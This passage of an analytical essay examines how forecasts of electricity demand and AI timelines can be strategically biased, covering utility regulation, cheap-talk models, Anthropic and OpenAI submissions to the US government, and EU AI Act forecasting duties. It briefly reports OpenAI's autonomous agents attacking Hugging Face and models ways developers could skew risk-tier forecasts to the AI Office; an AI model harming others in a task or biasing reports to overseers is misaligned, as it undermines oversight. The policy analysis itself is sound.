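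That return gives a utility a motive to overbuild only if it is higher than the return investors require, since they could have earned something elsewhere. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant, half of it with shareholders' money, and the regulator allows a 10 percent return on that half when shareholders would have accepted 8 percent. The shareholders receive $50 million a year, $10 million more than they required. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, developed the general argument and applied it to telephone and telegraph companies. They concluded that a monopoly with a regulated rate of return does not produce its output at the lowest cost. An electric utility would use too much capital.

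The utility needs a forecast because regulators want evidence of demand before they let it charge customers for a new plant. If the demand never arrives, shareholders bear some of the loss when the regulator judges the investment imprudent, and customers bear the rest. London Economics International therefore concludes that utilities have no strong incentive to be sceptical.

Utilities also talk to investors, who like growth. S&P Global reported in 2026 that expected earnings growth was still rising among utilities exposed to large new loads. Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of the utility group PPL, told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist", according to Fortune (2025). He may have been right, since PPL said that contracts, often with commitments of tens of millions of dollars, backed the projects in its forecast. Joe Dominguez, chief executive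 of the power producer Constellation, said that "the load is being overstated", according to Energy Central's *Utilities grapple with a multibillion question*. New utility plants could compete with the plants Constellation already owns. Both executives made claims that suited their companies, though they may also have believed them.

It is unclear how strongly the return on capital affects what utilities do. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s that found excess capital in electric utilities, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis say the earlier evidence is generally regarded as quite weak. Using four decades of US rate cases, they estimate that an extra percentage point of return on equity leads a utility to own 3 to 4 percent more capital. In electricity, the effect seems to come more from local distribution networks than from power plants or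 long-distance lines. They find that consumers lose much more from the generous return itself than from the extra capital. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it measures investment rather than forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence that utilities forecast high in order to build.

### When a high figure is honest

Utilities are also held responsible for blackouts. RMI's *Get a Load of This* (2025) found that US planners' ten-year forecasts of electricity demand between 2006 and 2023 were on average 17 percent too high. It lists three separate causes: the return on capital, the fear of shortages, and a failure to foresee gains in energy efficiency. All three push forecasts upwards, so the average error can't show how much each contributed.

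A planner who fears blackouts may prefer a high figure without deceiving anyone. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 GW, and each gigawatt of shortage does four times as much harm as a gigawatt of idle capacity. To minimize expected harm, the planner should add capacity until the chance of needing the next gigawatt falls to one in five. That happens at 72 GW, even though expected demand is 60 GW, so the best plan will turn out too large four times out of five.

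If the planner labels the 72 GW as expected demand, the same safety margin can be added twice, even if both the planner and the regulator are honest. A regulator who believed the label, assumed the same 20 GW of uncertainty on either side and applied the same four-to-one rule would approve 84 GW, which is more than demand could reach.

The preferred figure also depends on who pays for idle capacity. If the planner's company bears only a quarter of that cost, a shortage is sixteen times as bad for the company as a surplus, and it will prefer about 78 GW. The extra 6 GW comes from the company's private incentive, although the planner may sincerely describe all of it as caution.

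The four-to-one ratio is invented, but real forecasts have been too low and too high, with damaging results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake. In August 2020, nearly half a million Californians lost power when demand exceeded planning targets during a heat wave. In Washington State, a public power agency started five nuclear plants because it expected past growth to continue. It finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and some households in the region are still paying for the reactors that never produced electricity.

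Many planners now consider a shortage of generating capacity a greater danger than a surplus. Tsuchida (2024), in *Impact of Data Centers on the Grid*, warned of a "high potential cost of under-forecasting". Evolved Energy Research's *Navigating uncertainty in electricity planning* argues that surplus capacity would do less harm today than it did in the 1970s, because many existing plants are old and will need replacing and utilities can add solar panels and batteries in smaller steps. The argument is reasonable, but weaker for gas plants that serve data centres. London Economics International estimates that a data centre lasts about 15 years and a gas plant 30 to 40, so other customers could be left paying for the plant long after the data centre closes.

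The same logic applies to AI timelines. If preparing a year too late is four times as bad as preparing a year too early, a safety regulator should be ready by the date before which the capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving. Planning for that early date is careful, but an official who calls it the most likely date is misreporting the forecast.

### Reasons to give an early or a late date

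A developer can benefit from giving an early date to some audiences and a late one to others. An early date makes the company look valuable to investors and strengthens a request to government for faster permits or more electricity. But if a dangerous capability is close, a regulator has more reason to demand safeguards now, so the same company may prefer to give the regulator a later date. A developer with safeguards already in place might welcome urgent rules if its rivals would find them harder to meet. A low estimate of training compute helps a developer whose model is near the EU's compute threshold, but does little for one whose model is far above it.

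Regulators can gain from early dates too. An early date would be a good argument for hiring people at the AI Office to monitor frontier AI, but it also exposes the office to blame if it still isn't ready when the capability arrives. A late date gives the office more time, but makes it look complacent if progress is fast.

Elected governments have conflicting motives when they forecast how much power data centres will need. Texas expected its sales tax exemption for data centres to cost $1 billion in 2025, up from $157 million in 2023, according to London Economics International. A government defending an exemption that large wants to promise a lot of investment, but if voters are complaining about electricity bills, it would rather predict modest demand from the same data centres.

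Non-profits and academics also have a stake in forecasts. Think tanks and university centres that advise on AI risk can expect more grants, press coverage and invitations from ministers if powerful AI seems close and dangerous, which gives them a motive for alarming forecasts. But academics also have a reason to give late dates. Funding for AI research has collapsed after inflated promises before, and researchers who remember this may worry that another disappointment would discredit their field. A low forecast of electricity demand suits an environmental group that opposes new gas plants. The group that commissioned London Economics International's study had an interest in its conclusion, which is a good reason to check the calculations but doesn't make them wrong.

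### When several audiences hear the same forecast

A developer might tell a power planner that it needs a lot of compute, a safety regulator that dangerous systems are far away, and investors that powerful ones are close. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a large data centre can serve millions of users without training a dangerous model. If they do conflict, the developer has a problem when each audience can find out what the others were told.

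*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models this problem with a sender who knows which of two states is true. Suppose a capability will arrive either soon or later, and the developer always wants investors to believe "soon" and the regulator to believe "later". Neither audience can then trust what the developer tells it in private. The invented figures below show what the developer gains or loses if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

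| What is true | Gain with investors | Gain with the regulator | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soon | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Later | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Both totals are positive, so the developer does best by telling the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their examples include a firm that has reason to make its profits look high to get a high bond rating and low to keep wage demands down.

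Opposite motives alone don't guarantee an honest public forecast. They work in the table because each motive is stronger when it favours the truth. If investors' belief in "soon" were worth 3 to the developer whatever the truth, and the regulator's belief in "later" were always worth 1, the developer would say "soon" every time. When the stakes don't depend on the truth, they must be exactly equal for the developer to be honest in public. A second audience can also ruin communication that works in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. A developer might give a regulator an honest late date in private but not in front of investors.

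A firm can put investors ahead of another audience even when doing so costs it money. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of many American firms that, during the inflation of the 1970s, were reluctant to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered their taxes. One explanation is that the method would also have lowered the profits they reported to the stock market. The reported profits weren't cheap talk, because the tax bill depended directly on them, but this is a real case of one figure reaching two audiences with opposite effects.

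The developer may also prefer to say nothing. If investors already assume "soon" and the regulator assumes "later", the developer gets 3 from silence in either state, compared with 2 from telling the truth. A company may therefore do better with a vague public forecast than a precise one, even if people would believe the precise one.

Later work supports the idea that the presence of one audience can change what a sender tells another, but it does not support a general rule that public statements are more honest. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found in a laboratory experiment that adding a second audience changed how senders communicated with the first. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three possible states and found cases in which a sender is credible in private but not in public.

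The need to appeal to investors probably does little to stop developers from giving regulators late dates in AI timelines. Investors don't hear what a developer tells the AI Office in confidence, so a late date there won't discourage them. Even in public, a company can give investors a date for "AGI" and regulators a date for a particular risk tier, and few listeners could tell whether the two dates contradict each other.

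## What AI companies have told governments about timelines and power needs

Outsiders can't read developers' confidential filings with the AI Office, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also made forecasts in public documents for the US government. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, and Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI a week later. In July Anthropic published *Build AI in America* (2025), a longer case for new data centres and power plants. Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again in October.

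On 23 September 2026, chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported the meeting for the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. Amodei's date comes from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Глава Anthropic предупредил об угрозе ИИ для человечества* (2026).

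| Date and speaker | Forecast | Requests made alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March 2025, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027; training one model will take about 5 GW by 2027 | A national target of 50 extra GW for AI by 2027; faster permits; tighter chip export controls; government testing of models; wider federal use of AI |
| 13 March 2025, Lehane for OpenAI | The US AI sector is approaching AGI; no date and no power figure | Protection from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted material; government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans |
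| 21 July 2025, Anthropic | US AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028; one training run will use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028 | Federal land; faster permits and grid connections; new transmission lines |
| 27 October 2025, Lehane for OpenAI | OpenAI's announced US sites will reach nearly 7 GW, with over $400 billion invested in three years | A national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, for all uses; wider tax credits; loans; faster permits |
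| 23 September 2026, Amodei | At the current pace, AI could match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within one to two years, possibly sooner | A ban on AI-made biological weapons; ways to verify what models can do; common testing standards |

### Targets, needs and forecasts

Some of these figures, such as OpenAI's 100 GW a year, are targets rather than forecasts, so they can't turn out to be wrong. According to Lehane, the United States added 51 GW in 2024, so OpenAI was asking the country to build about twice as fast. The new capacity would meet ordinary demand and replace retiring plants as well as power AI.

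Anthropic's 50 GW figure also began as a target. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on an online forum, puts it at about 4 percent of US grid capacity. By July Anthropic was presenting 50 GW as the amount the industry would need and warning that the country was not on track to supply it. Nobody can check a claim about national need against a meter reading, as a utility can with a customer's request. If American AI draws 30 GW in 2028, Anthropic could say that it was right about the need and that the country failed to build enough.

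The timeline in the March submission is also imprecise. Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a remote worker would, works alone for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. It wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A company could write that sentence whether it put the chance of those dates at 10 percent or 60 percent. Elsewhere Anthropic was firmer about a later deadline, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

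OpenAI avoided naming a date for AGI. Lehane wrote that the sector was approaching it, but the most prominent deadline in his letter was 2030, the year by which he said China's ruling party was determined to overtake America. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that computers now take one to two years to beat humans on a new benchmark, down from 20. Officials could infer that AGI was close, and OpenAI had given no date that could later prove wrong.

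None of this wording establishes what either company believed. Comparing a forecast with other evidence can help, but only if that evidence would look different for an honest company than for a strategic one, meaning one that biases its forecasts to its advantage. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and that 80 percent of honest companies and 90 percent of strategic ones would name an early date. Hearing an early date should raise the official's suspicion from 50 to only 53 percent. Finding an internal plan with a much later date should raise it from 50 to 92 percent, if 60 percent of strategic companies would have such a plan but only 5 percent of honest ones would, through confusion. Most of the public evidence about AI timelines is more like the early date than the internal plan.

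### The same company before different audiences

In its submission to OSTP, Anthropic said that powerful AI systems "could" emerge "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. When it announced the submission on its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The announcement presented the earliest plausible date as the expected one and put the end of the window most of a year earlier.

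The bolder version appeared on the company's website, which is read by investors, customers and job applicants, the people an early date is most likely to attract. But the submission was also public, and a company that wanted to show officials a cautious date and investors a bold one would be foolish to publish both. People who write short announcements also often drop qualifications. Either an honest or a strategic company could have produced this difference, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed.

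A financing document would allow a much better comparison, because a company that misleads its investors can face lawsuits. If OpenAI had told lenders in October 2025 to expect 4 GW from the sites it described to OSTP as 7 GW, the gap would be hard to explain innocently. A later change in how much OpenAI planned to spend on compute by 2030 would be much easier to explain. Even if the original figure was honest, the company might have cut its plan because chips became cheaper or because it could not borrow enough. Two figures can show what the company believed only if they cover the same sites and period and date from about the same time.

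OpenAI also described competition differently to different audiences. In March 2025 Lehane told the White House that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and used this to argue against burdensome state laws. At the UN, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, Altman said that beating competitors was no reason for rash decisions and that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race. The statements don't strictly conflict, because Lehane was writing about China and Altman was talking about rival companies.

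Eighteen months had also passed, and OpenAI had new reasons for caution. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the same meeting about an attack on his company by OpenAI's autonomous agents. An honest company might well change its message after such an attack, so the change can't be attributed to the audience alone.

The governments at that meeting reacted differently to the same warnings. Ed Miliband, the UK foreign secretary, said that governments couldn't ignore the companies "because they are right", according to Borenstein and Peltz. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or create new global governance. These reactions look like the mix of believers and sceptics in the model of costly exaggeration, but Kratsios may have accepted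 the forecast that powerful AI was close and rejected only the remedy.

### Company figures and outside estimates

In July 2025, Anthropic cited four outside estimates of AI's power use, from Schneider Electric, the research firm SemiAnalysis, the RAND Corporation and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

| Estimate | What it covers | Power in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schneider Electric, 2023 | AI data centres worldwide | 14–19 GW |
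| SemiAnalysis, 2024 | AI computing equipment in the US, without cooling | 56 GW |
| RAND, 2025 | AI worldwide | 117 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | All US data centres | 74–132 GW |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | AI in the US | At least 50 GW |

The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power use. If its share of AI power use is the same, Schneider's figure implies less than 10 GW for American AI and RAND's implies a little under 60 GW. Anthropic's figure is therefore in line with the more recent estimates and well above the oldest one. This is mild evidence that Anthropic did not grossly inflate its figure, although it chose which estimates to cite. The outside estimates also depend partly on the industry. RAND extrapolated from the growth of chip production, and chip makers produce more when AI companies order more, so optimism among those companies can raise RAND's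 figure.

In calculating its total, Anthropic expected a handful of American companies to need about 5 GW each for their largest training runs, or 20 to 25 GW together. It then cited a common expectation that *inference*, the use of finished models, would take at least as much power as training. Doubling 20 to 25 gives 40 to 50, so "at least 50" starts at the top of that range and is a minimum only if inference takes more power than training. Anthropic also reported that leading developers and other experts expected a single model to need a 5 GW data centre between 2028 and 2030, and it planned for 2028, the earliest year. Both choices are defensible, but together they make the need look larger and more urgent.

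OpenAI's letter gives a figure of more than $400 billion for nearly 7 GW, or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 50 GW would cost almost $2.9 trillion. The actual cost would be lower because some of the 50 GW already existed in 2025 and prices may fall. Still, meeting a national need of that size would require companies to raise several times what OpenAI had announced for its own sites.

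It is harder to judge a company's sincerity by comparing timelines. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus crowd can show whether a company's date is unusual. But each forecaster has to choose a definition, and a panel may give a later date because it is forecasting something more demanding than Anthropic's "powerful AI". Even if the definitions matched, the company would have seen results from unreleased models that the panel had not. The company could therefore sincerely disagree with the panel, whether or not its own date was right.

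Lower outside forecasts aren't automatically an unbiased benchmark either. Estimates for 2028 rose several-fold between Schneider's in 2023 and RAND's in 2025, which suggests that at least some outsiders were slow to see how fast the industry would grow. The later figures are also forecasts, though, and might turn out to be too high.

### Forecasts that have begun to come due

Anthropic pushed its power forecast back by a year in less than five months, long before anyone could check it. In March 2025 it projected that training a single model would take about 5 GW by 2027. In July it expected 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, and even that assumed the United States would "unlock" its energy sector. The date for the 50 GW also moved from 2027 to 2028.

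This revision is slight evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because the company was still asking for faster permits in July and a lower figure for 2027 made that request less urgent. However, the March figure may have been careless, or the earlier date may have been so clearly out of reach by July that repeating it would have damaged Anthropic's credibility.

At the UN, Amodei said that four years earlier AI could barely write lines of code or solve high-school maths problems, but now it wrote most of Anthropic's code and solved well-known open problems in mathematics, according to Report. He still placed the "country of geniuses" in the future. So by his own account, the earliest date for powerful AI in the March 2025 submission had not been met by late September 2026, although a few months of 2026 and all of 2027 remained in the forecast window.

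His new window runs from about September 2027 to September 2028, compared with late 2026 to the end of 2027 in the submission. The forecast slipped by nine or ten months over a year and a half, though his "possibly sooner" leaves the old window open, and the quotation has passed through Russian, so the exact wording may differ. The remaining wait became shorter, but by less than the time that had passed, so the forecast doesn't fit some sceptics' suspicion that AGI is always a fixed number of years away. An honest forecaster who found progress slightly slower than expected would revise this way, but a strategic one might do the same to keep the forecast believable.

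Altman's estimate for AGI may have moved in the other direction. The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, reports that he changed it from 2030 to 2028 at a summit in India. This second-hand summary may have left out his caveats. If it is right, two companies that need a great deal of capital revised their dates in opposite directions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fundraising alone determines the dates.

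It will also be hard to settle whether powerful AI has arrived, because Anthropic's definition includes no test. Reasonable people could argue for years about whether a system matches Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". OpenAI's goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 has a similar problem, because OpenAI itself judges whether it succeeded. A company that assesses its own forecasts can bias the assessment as easily as the forecast, so a claim of success is weak evidence of what it believed when it set the date.

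### Spending and slowing down

Companies back some of their forecasts with money. OpenAI would be reckless to plan $400 billion of investment if it expected demand for computing to stall. But the plan is much weaker evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI, because the company needs data centres to serve ChatGPT's existing users, who numbered more than 800 million a week in October 2025 according to Lehane, whether or not a far more capable model arrives. The investment was also only planned, and a company can postpone a site that it has announced but not started building.

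Outsiders could learn more about a developer's timelines from spending whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a developer thinks AGI will arrive in 2027 and that the first company to build it will earn enormous profits. It should pay far more for a gigawatt delivered in 2026 than for one delivered in 2030. A developer that privately expected AGI in 2035 would care much less about getting the power early. Outsiders who saw the contracts could compare the prices, although a general shortage of power would also make early delivery expensive.

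Slowing down should cost a developer revenue, so it is stronger evidence than a warning. At the UN, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new release safe, Mint reported. That promise commits Anthropic to little, because Anthropic decides how much is necessary. Altman said that companies had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again, according to Zee News. Outsiders can check the claim about the past more easily, by finding out which training run stopped, for how long, and which release was late as a result.

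However, even an expensive pause is better evidence about a developer's current models than about when future ones will arrive. A developer that doesn't expect AGI until 2035 still has good reason to stop a training run that is producing an uncontrollable system now. A company may also pause to protect its reputation after its agents have attacked another business, or withhold a model because it is unfinished.

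Hu (胡, 2026) writes in *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？*, an opinion column on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, that Amodei had agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside Anthropic and watch development as it happens. The evaluators might learn what Anthropic's researchers expect and could compare it with what the company tells governments. Any benefit to the public would depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

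### Are the early dates salesmanship?

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made an early case for suspicion in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that pressures in and around the AI field push people towards short timelines and distort forecasts enough to matter. In her view, people may exaggerate without knowing it. She was also wary of secrecy, because a forecaster who says that AGI is near but that the reasons are too dangerous to publish is asking others to trust a claim they cannot check.

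The 2025 documents fit parts of this argument. An early date supported requests that would have helped the companies financially. Anthropic urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, which would make the government a very large customer. Lehane supported government guarantees to buy computing capacity. Anthropic also described how AI improves with more compute, citing internal research that outsiders can't inspect.

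Critics of Taylor's essay objected to the word "scam" because it implies that honest but biased forecasters are lying. Pressures that change what a forecaster believes produce optimism, not strategic bias. The critics also pointed out that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards long timelines. If so, a list of motives is not evidence for either side. Taylor replied that some such cases are stronger than others, and that a person who makes one need not also make the opposite one. That is fair, but the strength of her case depends on the strength of each motive, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Progress since then has been closer to what the people she criticised expected, at least on how much AI would matter in practice. That makes them look like better forecasters, but it doesn't show that they weren't exaggerating.

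A developer may have good reasons to keep the technical basis of a forecast secret, since publishing it could help rivals. It could still publish a probability for each year and say how much of its confidence rests on unpublished results. This would partly solve the problem of secrecy, but companies have mostly not done it. Officials would learn much more from "late 2026 or 2027" with a 30 percent chance attached than from "as soon as", without the developer revealing any research.

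A second defence of the companies is that a forecaster who wanted to avoid regulation would not keep announcing that dangerous systems are near. Along with its early date, Anthropic did tell OSTP that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. In 2026 Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards. According to Hu, Amodei's warnings about AI risk angered President Trump, which is a real disadvantage for a company that sells to the federal government.

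But OpenAI's March letter shows that an early date can also support a request for fewer rules. Lehane cited the approach of AGI and the threat of losing to China to argue that the federal government should shield companies from state laws, including those on the safety of the most advanced models. The argument depends on the race as much as on the date. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

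The companies' early timelines seem to have brought them more help than new obligations, at least in Washington. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the White House plan's recommendations reflected its March submission. It welcomed the plan's support for faster data-centre and energy permits, wider federal use of AI and stronger safety testing, but wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and the White House may have wanted faster permits anyway.

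The best evidence of sincerity comes from people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Hu reports him saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger still worked for a company that might benefit from seeming to hold a powerful technology, but Coxon had less reason to protect the company's message because he had left. Both men warned of danger without giving a date for powerful AI. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join these companies, so sincere employees can still be wrong.

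Their statements make it hard to believe that Anthropic's staff privately expect powerful AI in the 2040s and say 2027 to impress investors, because nobody who held that view would fear extinction by 2030. But the statements can't rule out a smaller exaggeration. An executive who privately expected powerful AI in 2029 could tell officials "as soon as 2027" and share every fear that Coxon described. Even a one-year shift matters to a government planning power supplies, because on Anthropic's July figures it is the difference between a 2 GW training site and a 5 GW one.

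## Forecasts that AI law requires from developers

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered the forecasts they sent to the US government, so each company chose what to predict and how vaguely. EU rules leave developers less choice about two forecasts. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to forecast when their models will reach the next systemic risk tier, and the AI Act requires all developers, including those that haven't signed the Code, to give notice if a model's training will pass 10²⁵ FLOPs.

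Most of the evidence on both duties is legal text, which shows what developers must tell the AI Office but not how honest their confidential answers are.

### The date of the next risk tier

The first duty is in Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. For each systemic risk that it has defined tiers for, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the current highest tier. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. A model counts even if the developer keeps it in-house.

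*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample answer for a hypothetical developer by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until the next tier. If a developer filled them in with 6, 14 and 30 months, an AI Office willing to accept a one in ten chance of being late would know to be ready in six months. It could not learn this from a single estimate of about 14 months. A developer that wanted less attention could change only the 10th percentile, from 6 months to 10. The forecast would look almost the same, but the Office would lose four months of preparation.

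The estimate is part of the signatory's safety framework. A signatory must confirm this framework within four weeks of sending the Commission its compute notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A late compute notice can therefore delay the timeline forecast. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. The signatory reassesses the framework at least every 12 months and records how and why it changed each version, so over a few years the Office can build a series of forecasts from each developer.

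Because the Code lets plans change, a developer faces few consequences when a date in that series slips, but a stricter rule could easily make forecasts worse. If the Office punished developers for missed dates, honest developers would protect themselves by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The Office can do more with the reasons that accompany the date. If a developer's own test results point to a crossing in eight months but its median forecast is 14 months, the Office can ask it to explain the six-month difference.

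### How the choice of tier moves the date

A developer can also forecast a later date, without misreporting anything, by setting a higher threshold for the tier. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's best model can manage four-hour challenges, and the length its models can manage doubles every six months. At that rate, the developer would expect to reach an eight-hour tier in six months and a 40-hour tier in about 20 months.

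The AI Office sees the definition of the tier along with the date, so it can take the definition into account when it reads a single framework. Comparing forecasts from different developers is harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' biological risk evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. An average of developers' dates for "the next tier" would mix forecasts of different events.

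The developer's evaluations also help decide when it has crossed the tier. A weak test can miss a capability the model already has, and a forecast that put the crossing too late will then seem correct. METR's draft provides for both internal and independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for cases where the developer can't find anyone qualified. An office that checks forecasts against outcomes would also need to check the tests.

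It is unclear how strongly developers want to give a late date. The Code ties safeguards to the tier itself, so forecasting an early crossing doesn't make them due any sooner. A late date mainly spares the developer questions about safeguards that are not ready. If the Office responded to early forecasts by expecting earlier safeguards the following year, the ratchet effect would give developers a second reason to forecast late. But a developer that crosses a tier long before its forecast date will seem to have missed something it should have foreseen.

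A developer may even want the AI Office to expect fast progress across the industry. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A developer that hoped to rely on one would benefit if the Office already believed that the developer's rivals were about to reach the same tier.

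With enough forecasts, the AI Office could detect a consistent bias. If developers are honest and judge the odds well, the crossing should come before the forecast's 10th percentile in about one case in ten. Four or more such early crossings in ten independent forecasts would happen by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time. However, one powerful new model can cross several tiers at once, so ten forecasts may amount to only three or four independent tests. Even a clear pattern of forecasts that put crossings too late would not show that developers had deliberately skewed them, since the same breakthrough could have surprised the whole industry.

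The duty also depends on developers choosing to sign the Code and stay in it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign, so Meta does not owe this estimate. According to the European Commission, signatories may withdraw at any time. That limits how hard the Office can press a reluctant company about the dates in its estimate.

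### What anonymity would do to the forecasts

Under the Code, a signatory may base its estimate partly on surveys and on forecasts it produces with other developers. On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories meet the AI Office, discussed supplying these by asking signatories forecasting questions twice a year and combining the answers into anonymised figures for the whole industry. Signatories worried about the consequences for their compliance, which is understandable because a developer that predicts an early crossing and then has no safeguards ready has provided evidence against itself.

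The model of costly exaggeration can be extended to this case. Suppose *n* developers share the same honest forecast, and each wants the AI Office to expect the crossing *b* months later. The Office believes the average answer. Each developer adds *x* months to its own answer and bears a misreporting cost of strength *k*. One extra month in a developer's answer moves the average by only 1/n of a month, but the developer bears the whole cost of that month. It stops adding months when

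(b − x)/n = kx

which gives x = b/(1 + nk). With one developer this is the earlier formula for a receiver who believes every report. The table uses invented figures, with each developer wanting a delay of 12 months.

| How developers answer | Developers | Misreporting cost, k | Delay added to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone and named | 1 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| In an average, at the same cost | 6 | 0.5 | 3 months |
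| In an average, at a fifth of the cost | 6 | 0.1 | 7.5 months |
| In an average, at almost no cost | 6 | 0.02 | 10.7 months |

Averaging gives each developer less reason to exaggerate, because only a sixth of its exaggeration reaches the average. But anonymity makes exaggerating safer, because nobody can hold a developer to a forecast they can't trace. In this model, the anonymous average of six forecasts is less biased than a named forecast only if anonymity reduces the penalty for misreporting by less than a factor of six. This threshold is the same if the AI Office subtracts the bias it expects.

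The effect of anonymity would therefore depend largely on who can see the names. If the AI Office knows who gave each answer and hides the names only from the public, a developer that lies still risks its credibility with its regulator. But this gives little protection to signatories who fear that the regulator will use their answers against them. If nobody knows the names, the main remaining deterrent to lying is the staff's own dislike of it.

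Signatories may also be able to infer something about each other's answers, despite the anonymity. If three developers answer and the published average is 18 months, a developer that answered 12 knows that the other two averaged 21. Each developer might therefore distort its answer to mislead its rivals, regardless of how it views the AI Office.

Fully anonymous answers would still help check the named ones. Suppose the same six developers forecast the same capability in both, and the forecasts average 20 months in their named frameworks but 12 months in their anonymous answers. The companies would have had the same information each time, so honest error could hardly explain the eight-month difference. This would be much better evidence of strategic bias than anything in the public record on AI timelines, although it would not identify which companies' forecasts were biased. The questions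 would have to use a common definition of the capability, because developers define their tiers differently.

Publishing the average could also feed a bias back into the forecasts. Suppose every developer expects a crossing in 12 months but adds six months to its survey answer. The first average is 18. Before the next survey, each developer revises its expectation to 15 months, halfway between its own 12 and the published 18, and adds six again. Ignoring the time that passes between surveys, the averages run 18, 21, 22.5 and so on towards 24. The developers end up expecting a crossing in 18 months and reporting 24. Half of the 12-month gap between their original expectation and their final report is now honest error, and each developer can cite the industry average to justify it.

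The AI Office promised to set out its approach to these aggregate forecasts. CADE's list of topics for the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026 covers post-release monitoring of models, marginal-risk clauses and copyright, but not the forecasts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) advises signatories on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, and does not deal with the forecasts either.

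### Notice of a large training run

The second duty is binding law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In the second case the notice is a forecast, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports the AI Office's view that notice can be due before training is complete.

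A regulator might prefer to measure what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Its advantage is that it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. For a standard language model, engineers use the approximation

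training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the factor of 6 covers about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

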